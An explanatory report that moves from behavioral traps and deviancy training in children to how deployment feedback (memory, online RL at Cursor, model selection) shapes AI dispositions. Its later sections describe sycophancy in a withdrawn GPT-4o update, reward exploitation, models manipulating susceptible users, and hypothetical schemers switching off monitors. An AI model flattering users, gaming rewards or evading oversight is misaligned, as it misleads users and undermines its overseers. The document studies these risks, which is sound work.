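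A staff member who listens to the conversation but doesn't watch faces will miss much of this. The other inmates also have an advantage over any token program because they are there at every meal and can respond within a second. This could be one reason the girls in Seymour and Stokes's study had not responded to the staff's tokens.

The evidence is observational, so it leaves some doubt about whether the grins maintain the boasting. Young people who arrive with a long history of delinquency may keep boasting for months whatever their companions do.

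### How parents and children train each other

Gerald Patterson, one of the three researchers, also developed an influential account of aggression at home. In it, parent and child each use unpleasant behavior to control the other, and each is reinforced when the other gives in. Most of this reinforcement is negative, meaning that the behavior is strengthened because something unpleasant stops. The table shows an invented example of a mother and son over two evenings.

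| What happens | Behavior reinforced | Reinforcer |
|---|---|---|
| She tells him to turn off his game, he screams, and she drops the demand | His screaming | The demand ends |
| He stops screaming once she gives in | Her giving in | The noise ends |
| The next evening she shouts, and he turns off the game | Her shouting | He does as she asked |
| She stops shouting once he obeys | His obeying when she shouts | The shouting ends |

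The pattern is hard to break because both of them get what they want at each step. It can also escalate. If the mother resolves to ignore whining but gives in when her son screams, she extinguishes the whining and reinforces the screaming. If she holds out on most evenings and gives in on a few, the screaming will fade even more slowly.

According to *When Being Bad Feels Good*, a systematic review of positive emotion and antisocial behavior, these exchanges also extinguish warm interactions and may spread to school and other children. The son might ask politely for five more minutes and get no answer because his mother is busy. If he then screams and gets the five minutes, he has less reason to ask politely next time. At school, he may find that screaming also gets a classmate to give up a toy.

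Stuart cited research by Patterson and Reid that found coercion to be more common than reciprocity in the families of delinquents. His own research had found that these families had fewer positive exchanges than other families. He also argued that a family can contribute to delinquency without rewarding it, if it reinforces good behavior too little compared with what the community offers for antisocial behavior. Herrnstein's equation describes this competition. For example, a father who praises his son once a week may be doing too little if the boy's friends admire his shoplifting every afternoon.

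Comparisons between families cannot show whether the parents' coercion or the child's aggression came first. A boy who is irritable from birth may wear his parents down until they shout and give in, so their coercion would be partly a result of his behavior. Patterson's account allows for this, since it holds that the child also trains the parent. But when this happens, differences between families overstate how much of the aggression the parents produced.

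### Group programs that made adolescents worse

Programs for troubled adolescents often bring them together in groups, which gives them a chance to reinforce each other's behavior. In *When interventions harm*, Dishion, McCord and Poulin (1999) warned that such programs could increase the problems they were meant to reduce. They drew on research showing that "deviancy training", in which adolescent friends reward each other's talk about breaking rules, predicted later increases in delinquency, drug use and violence. They also cited two controlled studies in which adolescents who took part in a program did worse than those who did not.

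One was the Adolescent Transitions Program, which placed high-risk young people in cognitive-behavioral groups. Poulin, Dishion and Burraston (2001) reported that the program contributed to increases in self-reported smoking and teacher-reported delinquency over three years. Those who were least delinquent at the start were especially affected, which fits the theory because they probably had the most to learn from the others. *Substance Use Outcomes from Two Formats of a Cognitive-Behavioral Intervention* adds that deviancy training during unstructured transitions in the groups predicted the growth in both problems. The leaders may have taught their lessons well, but what happened between activities may have undone some of the benefit.

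The other was the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, a randomized experiment with 506 boys in Massachusetts. From 1939 to 1945, counselors visited the boys in the treatment group about twice a month, tutored them, took them on trips and encouraged them to go to summer camps. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2022) describe the follow-ups in *Cohort Profile*. Those done 3 and 11 years after the program found no significant effect on crime. After 30 years, however, Joan McCord found that treated men were more likely to show signs of alcoholism and mental illness and to have died before 35. Among men with any conviction, those who had been treated were also more likely to have several. She later traced much of the harm to boys who had gone to summer camp, where they had plenty of unsupervised time together.

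Both studies are weaker evidence for deviancy training than they first appear. Weiss, Caron and colleagues reexamined them in *Iatrogenic Effects of Group Treatment for Antisocial Youth* (2005). In the Adolescent Transitions Program, breath tests for carbon monoxide, which measure smoking more reliably than self-report, showed an increase that was not significant. Parents reported no significant change in problem behavior at one year, and the original researchers formed the hypothesis of harm after seeing the data. In Cambridge and Somerville, little of the program took place in groups. The counselors chose which boys went to camp and may have picked those who were already doing badly. If friendships made at camp caused the harm, it should also have appeared before 30 years had passed. Welsh and colleagues add that researchers who followed the men to age 90 could no longer detect an effect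 on mortality.

Weiss and colleagues also questioned whether a treatment group could add much to the influence of friends outside it. Adolescents spend about a third of their waking hours with peers, or about 37 of 112 hours a week, so a weekly 90-minute session would add only 4% to that time. But an hour in treatment may not have the same influence as an hour elsewhere. Adults in a session can interrupt a boast, which should weaken its effect, or they can give the group someone to defy, which might strengthen it. Weiss and colleagues knew of no research comparing the strength of peer reinforcement inside and outside treatment.

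The meta-analysis by Weiss and colleagues covered 66 studies of treatment for aggression and other conduct problems. Treatments with a peer group improved behavior by an average of 0.79 standard deviations, compared with 0.68 for treatments without one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Peer-group treatments were also significantly less likely than the others to leave participants worse off than the comparison group. Weiss and colleagues then examined groups made up entirely of antisocial 10- to 14-year-olds, where harm seemed most likely. The average effect was still positive, at 0.52, and only 1 of 11 treatments had a negative effect. Of their 18 tests, 17 did not support the idea that groups do harm.

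These results make it unlikely that well-run treatment groups usually backfire. They are weaker evidence about loosely supervised groups, because 87% of the group treatments used behavioral techniques, generally in structured lessons. Negative results may also have gone unpublished, although excluding the smallest studies changed little. Weiss and colleagues considered the evidence for deviancy training outside treatment convincing. Welsh and Rocque (2014), reviewing crime prevention programs with harmful effects, still listed deviancy training among the leading explanations for the harm, along with bad theory and poor implementation. Group leaders therefore have little reason to refuse to treat adolescents together, although it makes sense to plan what the adolescents will do during breaks.

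### Platt's social traps

John Platt, a systems theorist at the University of Michigan, gave the word "trap" another meaning in psychology. In *Social Traps* (1973), he used principles of reinforcement to analyze situations in which people or whole societies start doing something that later proves harmful and hard to stop. In a typical social trap, a behavior brings a reward at once and harm much later. A cigarette relieves a craving within seconds, while lung cancer may take decades to appear. The immediate reward has more influence because it follows one particular act, whereas the delayed harm could result from thousands of earlier acts.

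In other social traps, the reward goes to one person and the harm to a group. Each farmer who puts another cow on a shared pasture gains from it, but if they all do so, they destroy the grass. Platt also described "sliding reinforcers", which weaken or turn into punishment as a person repeats the behavior. Someone who starts taking a drug for fun with friends may come to need it and regret it for most of the day.

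Baer and Wolf's behavioral trap depends on where the lasting support for a behavior comes from, while Platt's social trap depends on a conflict between the behavior's consequences. A girl whose playmates keep her in their games is in a behavioral trap, but not in a social trap unless the games later harm her. A man who overeats alone is in a social trap but not a behavioral trap, because no community maintains his eating. An office worker who smokes outside with colleagues is in both, because they reward him for joining them and the smoke damages his lungs.

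Platt's closest equivalent to a behavioral trap is the "invisible chain", a loop in which people keep reinforcing each other's behavior. He considered such loops neither good nor bad in themselves, since a working society needs thousands of them. Gangs show how hard a harmful loop can be to undo. Members reward each other for slashing tires, rival gangs and the police supply excitement, and some neighbors protect and applaud them. Platt thought lasting change would require interrupting all of these loops. Persuading one boy to leave the gang might help him, but it would not remove the reinforcers that attracted him.

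Platt was more hopeful about single loops that an outsider could change. In work he described, Tharp and Wetzel looked for a teacher or adult friend who saw a delinquent child every day. This person gave the child marks for paying attention or reading, for example, and the child could exchange the marks for extra television or horseback riding. Within a few weeks, the child's behavior began to change, and so did the attitudes of parents, teachers and police. His friends began to admire him for different things. Tharp and Wetzel could then withdraw. If Platt's description is accurate, they had turned a community that supported delinquency into one that supported better behavior, which is more ambitious than handing the behavior over to a community that would already support it.

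### Good behavior that costs something

Platt called the reverse of a social trap a fence. In a fence, an unpleasant immediate consequence stops people from doing something that would benefit them or others later. In his example, a mattress has fallen onto a busy road and caused a long traffic jam. The drivers who reach it could move it, but that would take several minutes and perhaps put them in some danger, just when they are finally free to drive on. So they steer around it, and everyone behind them keeps waiting.

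The immediate consequences of sharing and helping often discourage them, too. *Generalization and Maintenance of Prosocial Skills* gives the example of a mother who asks her child for the last of a cookie. A child who hands it over loses the treat, so sharing may be punished immediately. Likewise, someone who opens a jar for a friend has to put down a book and make an effort, while someone who refuses can go on reading. The review concludes that the immediate consequences cannot explain why people share and help, let alone why they keep doing so throughout their lives.

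This makes sharing harder than play for everyday consequences to sustain once praise ends. When a teacher stops praising a girl for joining games, she may get nothing for her next approach, but she usually loses little by making it. A boy who is no longer praised for sharing his crayons still loses the crayons each time he shares. The praise may have been outweighing that loss, so his sharing could disappear faster than extinction alone would predict.

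A teacher can make sharing less of a loss or make its benefit come sooner. She might begin with a toy that works better with two children, so the boy gains something as soon as he shares it. Or she might keep turns to a minute, so he learns that he will get the crayons back. Both methods have limits, because a child who shares only when he benefits has not learned to give away the last piece of a cookie. That kind of generosity may need support from the family's approval or from the child's own pleasure in making someone happy.

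Adults also overlook good behavior that suits them. Strain and colleagues (1983) found that teachers seldom rewarded pupils for complying with their requests. A pupil who sits down when asked gives the teacher no reason to keep looking at him, while one who refuses gets a second request and perhaps a conversation. If he enjoys the attention, it may reinforce his refusal. Many pupils comply anyway, perhaps to avoid a reprimand or because the lesson interests them, but practitioners should not count on teachers to reward compliance enough to maintain it after a program ends.

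### When the learner drifts

In the cases so far, good behavior declined because its consequences were weak, unfavorable or missing. Keller and Marian Breland found that trained behavior can also decline while the reward is still available. They trained animals for shows and advertisements, working with more than 6,000 animals of 38 species over 14 years. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes failures that their training in behaviorism had not prepared them for.

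Trainers taught pigs to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five coins for each portion of food. At first, a pig ran back and forth eagerly. After some weeks or months, it began to drop the coins on the way, push them along the ground with its snout and toss them in the air. Eventually it needed about 10 minutes to move four coins six feet, and it no longer got enough food in a day. Making the pigs hungrier did not help. A raccoon that had to put two coins in a box spent minutes rubbing them together instead, and the rubbing got worse although it never brought food.

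The Brelands called this "instinctive drift". The pigs were rooting and the raccoon was handling the coins as raccoons handle food such as crayfish, so each trained response had drifted toward the animal's natural way of getting food. These were trainers' case reports without control groups, and the Brelands chose them from a larger number of failures. Later researchers suggested a more specific explanation, that the animals may have started to treat the coins as food because the coins regularly came before it. On this view, the training itself produced the drift.

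Under either explanation, a reliable reward is not always enough to keep a behavior in its trained form. The learner has tendencies of its own, and the setting can strengthen them. For example, chickens that had learned to peck plastic capsules off a slide usually didn't start dragging the capsules into the cage and pounding them until the capsules began rolling toward the birds. Children's behavior may not drift for the same reasons as pigs' behavior, but a practitioner should watch how a behavior changes as well as whether its reinforcer is still there.

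Sometimes a trainer can use what a learner already tends to do. The Brelands wanted chickens to stand on a platform for 12 to 15 seconds, but more than half of them scratched at it vigorously. So the Brelands added a tune and presented the scratching as a dance. The teacher who built arithmetic around a pupil's baseball cards also used an existing tendency.

### Who chooses the community?

Teaching only what a setting will reinforce, as Ayllon and Azrin advised, makes it more likely that everyday consequences will take over from the program, but it also gives the people there a large say in what the learner becomes. In 1972, Winett and Winkler criticized behavior modification in classrooms for teaching pupils mainly to be still, quiet and docile. A school may reinforce those behaviors for years, so a program that taught them could pass every test of maintenance even if it helped the teacher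 more than the child.

Many autistic people raise a similar objection about masking, which means hiding autistic traits to fit in. A girl who flaps her hands when she is happy may find that classmates include her more often when she keeps still. If a therapist teaches her to keep still and her classmates' inclusion then maintains the behavior, the program has created a textbook behavioral trap. But in a 2017 study by Hull and colleagues, autistic adults who masked to fit in and make connections also described it as exhausting. Masking can therefore also be a social trap in Platt's sense, because acceptance comes at once and the exhaustion builds up later. If the therapist followed up by checking only whether the girl still kept from flapping, the program would look successful even if masking was exhausting her.

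One reply from behavior analysts is that the people affected should judge a program's goals as well as its results. Montrose Wolf, who had introduced the behavioral trap with Baer, argued for this in 1978 under the name "social validity". It is hard to decide whose judgment counts, because parents and teachers may be delighted with a quiet child, and a four-year-old who hardly speaks cannot easily explain what keeping still is like for her. Some practitioners therefore also look for the child's assent, and treat pulling away or crying as a reason to stop and reconsider.

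Another reply is that teaching a social skill gives a person more choice. A boy who does not know how to join a game cannot have the company of other children even if he wants it, and leaving him alone at the edge of the yard is also a decision adults make for him. This is a strong argument for teaching him to offer another child a bucket, but a weaker one for teaching him to make eye contact or keep his hands still, which may only make him look less autistic. He also has little real choice if the other children accept him only when he hides how he normally behaves.

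Practitioners can also try to change what the community reinforces. They might teach classmates to recognize that a boy who lines up his cars beside theirs is trying to join in, or introduce him to children who share his interest in trains. He could then have company without masking. This requires more of the other children, and the benefit may not last when he changes schools.

Letting him choose between groups would give some evidence of what he wants, but it would not be conclusive, because past reinforcement has shaped his preferences too. A boy whom adults have praised for years for sitting quietly with the popular children may choose them out of habit, or because he has never had the chance to try other company.

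## What can strengthen or weaken an AI's dispositions after deployment?

Children, patients and the Brelands' pigs kept learning after their trainers had taught them the intended behavior. If classmates ignored a girl, she approached them less often. A language model with fixed weights doesn't change in this way. Users may thank a chatbot for admitting uncertainty or leave in annoyance, but it will be as likely to admit uncertainty to the next user as it was at release. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) makes the same point about agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools. It reports that in many organizations, such an agent never gets better at its job.

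Behavioral traps were meant to keep learned behavior from being extinguished. A model that is fixed after deployment doesn't have this problem, so it doesn't need a natural community of reinforcement to maintain what it learned, but such a community can't improve it either.

In the 2026 preprint *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues treat a system's output as a draw from a probability distribution p(· | z, x), where x is the current input and z is the system's internal state, including its weights, its memories and the conversation so far. In a frozen system z never changes, so the same question always has the same chances of each answer. Users' reactions affect later behavior only if something carries them into z or someone replaces the system. The table lists four ways this happens.

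| Route | Consequence of the behavior | What it changes | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation within a conversation | The user's next message, or the result of an action | The text the model is working from | At once, until the conversation ends |
| Stored memory | A correction, verdict or reaction | Notes or skills that the system reads later | From the next task, until something deletes the note |
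| Retraining | Ratings, logs or live outcomes | The weights | Hours to months |
| Selection | Developers or customers keep or drop a model | Which models remain in use | Usually months |

### Adaptation within a conversation

If a user asks a chatbot to stop opening every answer with a compliment, it will probably stop, because the request is now part of the text it uses to produce each reply. When the user starts a new conversation, the compliments return. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) notes that this kind of learning makes no lasting change and can't exceed the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

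One sentence from the user can end the compliments immediately, whereas extinction usually takes many unrewarded attempts, so the change is more like following an instruction than losing a habit. Reactions can still build up over a long conversation, and Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that a long context can lock a system into one way of behaving.

This route works well within its limits. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) compares ways of helping models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4 learn from experience. One leaves the whole history in the context, another has the model keep its own notes, and a third automatically extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* reports that keeping the full context beat several purpose-built memory systems on this benchmark.

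### Stored memory

Tablan and colleagues tested whether a model with fixed weights could learn from feedback by keeping notes. Their agents answered simulated bank customers in 97 tasks and attempted each task four times. After each attempt, the agent wrote a rule of the form "when this happens, do that" into an external memory, which it could search during later attempts. In one condition, the agent's only feedback was whether it had succeeded. In another, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. A comparison agent could search the bank's policy documents but kept no notes.

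With Mistral Large, the agent succeeded 1.6 times as often as the comparison agent when it learned only whether it had succeeded, and 2.6 times as often when it also received corrections. With a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, corrections raised the success rate from about 25% to 40%. The weights did not change, so the improvement came from the notes.

These gains probably overstate what memory would do in a real bank. Tasks were repeated, so an agent could sometimes look up the answer in an earlier correction. The feedback was also always right, unlike feedback from real customers. The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) sets a stricter standard for learning, requiring that a gain survive delay and interference, stay open to revision, and transfer beyond the remembered episodes.

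A when-then rule is close to a written disposition, since it ties a way of acting to a kind of situation. It is stored outside the model, so another model can adopt it. Tablan and colleagues had each of two models read the other's notes. Mistral's success rate rose by 22 percentage points when it used Sonnet's notes, and Sonnet's rose by 7 points when it used Mistral's. A customer's correction of one model could therefore shape its successor without training. A written disposition can also vanish without extinction if the memory system deletes or shortens the note. Tablan and colleagues cite Zahn and Chana, who found that compressing an agent's context lost 60% of its facts and silently dropped limits on its behavior.

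Some systems also reinforce their memories. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) treats a user's next message as a weak reward. If she continues without correcting the assistant or repeating her preferences, the system shifts a numerical profile of her toward the memories it just used, making it more likely to retrieve similar ones. If she complains, it shifts the profile away from those memories.

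The more often a system retrieves a memory, the more chances that memory has to be rewarded. Pacchiardi and colleagues think that stored content could reinforce itself this way, and that a system might have several stable patterns of behavior, with early experience determining which one it reaches. In the nursery yard of the worked example, a girl's starting rate of approaches similarly determined whether they lasted or faded. Two copies of an assistant might acquire different habits because their first few users reacted differently. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this plausible but have not demonstrated it. They also point out that no number of harmless test runs can rule out a second stable pattern, though a single run can reveal one.

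### Retraining on live outcomes

Retraining is the closest equivalent of reinforcement in animals because it changes the AI's weights. Developers can retrain slowly, by training a successor on months of records, or quickly, while people are using the system. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) describes combining the two in a cycle of learning during deployment, further analysis between deployments, and a new release.

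The company Cursor has published an unusually clear account of the fast version. Its code editor includes a model called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and, if confident enough, shows it as a suggestion that she can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025) reports in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles over 400 million requests a day, which gives Cursor many accepted and rejected suggestions to train on.

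Cursor first turns each outcome into a number. Suppose it wants the model to show a suggestion only when the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. It can give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The average reward is positive only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance gets an average reward of 0.15. One with a 10% chance gets −0.15, so the model does better by not showing it. The reward Cursor actually uses is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion, among other things.

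The training algorithm then has to turn rewards into changes in the weights. Let π(a | s, θ) be the probability that a model with weights θ takes action a in situation s, let R(s, a) be the reward, and let J be the average reward. The policy gradient theorem states that

∇J(θ) = E[∇log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a)]

The left side is the direction of weight change that raises the average reward fastest. On the right, ∇log π is the direction that makes a particular action more likely. The algorithm multiplies it by the reward the action earned and averages over many actions. An accepted suggestion therefore moves the weights toward making that suggestion again, and a rejected one moves them away from it a third as strongly.

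A simplified case shows that this method only weakly reinforces suggestions the model rarely shows. Suppose a single adjustable number determines, through a logistic function, the probability q that the model shows a certain kind of suggestion. If programmers would accept a fraction p of these suggestions, the average push on that number is q(1 − q)(p − 0.25). When p is 40% and the model shows the suggestions half the time, the push is 0.0375. When the model shows them only 1% of the time, the push is about 25 times weaker, although programmers would like them just as much. Teachers in the study by Buell and colleagues had to prime the three-year-old for much the same reason.

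Other designers have tried to get around this. *Deep Personalization* (2026) describes Coco, an assistant that runs on a user's own device and decides when to offer help. It records a 1 when the user accepts an offer and a 0 when she rejects it. It also searches its records for times when it stayed silent but she seemed to need help, such as when she kept repeating the same operation. This lets it learn from the times it did nothing, though a person who repeats an operation may not want to be interrupted.

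Cursor's formula also requires the actions to come from the model it is updating. Once the weights change, the old records come from a slightly different model, so Cursor releases the new version to users and collects new outcomes. In 2025, each round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, described how Cursor uses a similar process to train Composer, a model that edits files and runs commands. Each cycle begins with billions of tokens, or small pieces of text, from users' interactions with the current version. Cursor converts the users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the weights and tests the result for significant regressions. If it passes, Cursor releases it about five hours after the cycle began. Cursor trains mostly on simulated tasks, but it also uses live interactions because it finds programmers much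 harder to simulate than their computers. Live rewards are noisy, so each update needs a large batch of data, and the model can learn to exploit flaws in how Cursor calculates them.

Tab's learning differs from the girl's in two ways. First, the girl in the yard learns from her own playmates, but Tab learns from all its users at once, so a programmer who rejects long suggestions all day barely affects the model she will use tomorrow. Second, the girl's playmates can reinforce her without anyone's help. A programmer presses the Tab key for her own reasons, but this changes the model only because Cursor records the keypress and assigns it a value. That value may be a poor measure of whether she found the suggestion useful. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method that records a rejection if the user does not press Tab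 within ten seconds, even if she was answering the phone.

### Selection among models

Developers and customers can change how AIs behave overall by keeping some models and dropping others, without changing any individual model. In the same way, a shop that fires every curt clerk will end up with polite staff even if nobody's manners improve.

The selection often begins before a full release. Developers run A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a team developing chat models switched from one reinforcement learning method to another because the second produced better engagement in A/B tests. Users' behavior thus helped select both the models and the method used to train later ones.

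*The Resource Frame* uses this kind of selection to distinguish AI development from biological evolution. An animal that fails to keep itself alive stops passing on its traits, so evolution favors self-preservation. Developers select weights, architectures, training procedures and data by how well they serve a purpose. They can delete a model and reuse its training data, so a disposition may spread even if none of the earlier models that had it survive.

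Selection is also less precise than retraining, because a reward can strengthen one kind of response, while a customer has to accept or reject a whole model. If programmers choose a model because it writes good code, they also keep its tendency to flatter them, unless a rival model writes equally good code without the flattery.

### How common these routes are

Pacchiardi and colleagues write that AI products already commonly adapt within a conversation and use stored memory, such as ChatGPT's memory across sessions. They describe changing a model's weights after deployment as still under research.

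That description needs some qualification, because Cursor was already doing it commercially. The difference is partly one of definition, because Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new versions released by a provider. Excluding them is sensible when versions appear twice a year, but harder when a new one may appear every five hours.

Jain called Cursor's approach unusual in 2025 and wrote that most other providers trained on fixed datasets or paid labelers and released a new model every few months. In July 2026, Tablan and colleagues still described agents' weights as updated infrequently, if at all, though they sell a memory system and so have an interest in that contrast. Slower retraining on live data also occurs outside Cursor. *InitGen* (2026) describes a production assistant that suggests conversation starters, and its developers updated the model with recent data on what users clicked.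 These individual cases and expert impressions don't establish what share of AI products retrain on live outcomes. The evidence up to late 2026 suggests that memory is common and that retraining within hours happens but is probably still rare.

### The behavioral selection model

Retraining and selection favor some dispositions over others. In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model to predict which ones. They analyzed an AI in terms of cognitive patterns, the pieces of its processing that drive its choices. A pattern is more likely to influence the AI's behavior in deployment if the actions it leads to during training cause training to keep it.

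*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a later restatement by Mallen, describes three families of motivation that could do this. A fitness-seeker wants reward, or influence in deployment, for its own sake. A schemer wants that influence as a means to some other long-term goal. A kludge is a mix of narrower aims that training happened to reward, such as making a program pass its tests or agreeing with the user.

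All three could behave identically in training and receive the same reward, but they would behave differently once circumstances changed. If an AI in deployment could switch off the system that monitors it, a schemer might do so to gain power, while a kludge that only cared about passing tests would probably have no reason to. People's motives can be hard to tell apart in the same way. One child may share her biscuits for praise and another so that nobody calls her mean, and their teacher may see no difference until she stops praising them.

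The model was built to explain what training produces, but it also applies after release whenever live outcomes are used to update the weights. If a pattern in Tab produces suggestions that programmers accept, the next update will tend to strengthen that pattern. This selection stops when the weights are fixed and no one is choosing among models.

Mallen notes that the model leaves out many of the concrete paths by which a motivation might arise. It also leaves out how an AI's own reflection might change its motivations, which he thinks could be the dominant cause. He thinks human motivations owe a great deal to cultural evolution as well as natural selection, and he similarly expects AI motivations to change during deployment, particularly if AI systems become better at communicating with each other, remembering and controlling their own learning. The arithmetic of the policy gradient also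 suggests that training can hardly strengthen a pattern that almost never affects what an AI does, however much reward the pattern would earn.

### Turner's objection

Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that we should not generally expect reinforcement learning to produce agents that want reward, because of what reward does inside a network. He called such an agent a reward optimizer and defined it as one that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

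Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a bin. The reward strengthens the computations that led to the act, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. If the robot was not thinking about the button, the reward does not strengthen such thoughts. The robot may later work out that the button controls its training, but by then training has made it inclined to put trash away, and it has no particular reason to want the button pressed. Turner therefore saw reward as a reinforcement schedule that shapes an agent's thinking, not as a statement of its goal.

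Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argued that it selects equally for whatever goes along with the reward. If an agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favors agents that seek reward, but also those that seek the goal or red things. He added that evolution selected animals for spreading their genes without producing animals that have this as their aim.

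The objection is strongest against the claim that fitness-seekers are inevitable, but Mallen does not claim this. The kludges he describes are close to what Turner expected. Both accept that selection for reward does not determine what motivates an AI, so any prediction that AIs will become fitness-seekers needs a further argument, for example that one simple goal works across many tasks.

Turner limited his argument to a class of methods that includes policy gradients, which Cursor used for Tab. He also noted that he had not analyzed reinforcement learning that starts from a language model. That is a serious gap, because a language model has already been trained on a lot of text about reward and about AI systems that pursue it. Thoughts about reward may therefore be present from the start, and reward could strengthen them. Turner has since accepted this and now considers reward-seeking more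 likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect it to emerge spontaneously from ordinary training.

Tab is an example of how little we can infer from a reward about what it has strengthened. Jain presumes that the model learned to estimate the chance that a programmer will accept a suggestion, or at least whether that chance exceeds 25%, but Cursor left that to the training algorithm. A weather forecaster can predict rain without wanting it, and the model could likewise make this estimate without wanting the suggestion to be accepted.

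## What has deployment feedback done to AI behavior so far?

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

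### OpenAI's withdrawn update

OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had convinced its staff that something was wrong, and they changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began returning all users to the earlier version.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of why an update made its model more sycophantic. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably amplified the shift.

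An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the primary signal but 3 points higher on users' ratings. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight and users' ratings have the rest, the flattering answer ends up 0.6 points behind. Lowering the primary signal's weight to 70% puts the flattering answer 0.2 points ahead, so training starts to favor it even though users like flattery no more than before.

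User approval also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. The company first gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but the release checks included no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users. Those signals included thumbs ratings, so the company judged the model partly by a measure it had also used in training. This is similar to a nursery teacher praising a girl for joining games and then judging the program by how often she had praised her.

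OpenAI published no figures for the rise in sycophancy and did not report testing the changes one at a time, so we can't tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed. In its first statement, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. It later added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over such problems, even when user tests look good.

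User feedback also helped end the episode, as people's reactions after the full release were among the reasons OpenAI dropped the model. Feedback thus worked against the disposition it had probably strengthened a few weeks earlier. The difference was that OpenAI's staff were now interpreting the reactions, whereas in training an algorithm had added up the ratings.

### Do people prefer sycophantic models?

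OpenAI's explanation assumes that people reward agreement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They began with 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum judged that every one of these writers had behaved badly, but eleven AI models disagreed in 51% of cases on average.

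The researchers then ran two randomized experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in such a dispute and read an AI's reply. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the model again. Those who chatted with the sycophantic version were also more convinced they had been right and 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

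These experiments did not test any route of change, because the researchers didn't retrain a model or choose one for release. They also measured only what people said they would do, and people who say they would come back may not.

The live chats probably made the sycophantic model look better than it would have beside a good adviser, because the researchers had instructed the other version to treat the user's actions as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. Many people would prefer flattery to that, but some of them might prefer a balanced answer to either. The 13% is therefore a poor guide to how many users a company would lose by making its chatbot more frank.

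In 2024, Marcus Williams and colleagues found that models trained on the approval of simulated users could learn to manipulate the few who were susceptible while treating the others normally.

### Heart reactions at Meta

Meta has published a more informative test of retraining, with real users and a proper comparison group. Users of its chatbot can attach a heart to a response, but do so for only about 1 in 1,000. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose hearts as a reward partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be active in their second week.

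The researchers trained a model to predict whether a response would receive a heart, then used its predictions as a reward for Llama 3, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They trained three versions, with identical rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts. They then randomly assigned users to the versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

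| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts per million responses | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The feedback had its intended effect, since users gave 28% more hearts to the version that weighted hearts most heavily. That version's tone became more cheerful, and its largest gains came in role-playing, relationship support and casual company. The smaller gain of 9.7% is less certain, because its margin of error runs from under 1% to about 19% and the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person may have sent many.

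The rise in goodbyes was an unwanted side effect. People often give a heart as they finish a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. Much of this link probably arose because the conversation was ending anyway, but the training algorithm could not separate correlation from cause, so it reinforced goodbyes as if they had caused the hearts.

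One heart-trained version answered a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In some conversations, the version with the most weight on hearts said goodbye turn after turn to someone typing gibberish.

Hearts may also have become a worse measure of satisfaction once Meta trained a model to get them. The researchers had found that hearts were correlated with users returning, but no model was being trained to get hearts at the time. A model that gets more hearts by closing conversations early could still lose users. The researchers did not report whether people came back during the experiment.

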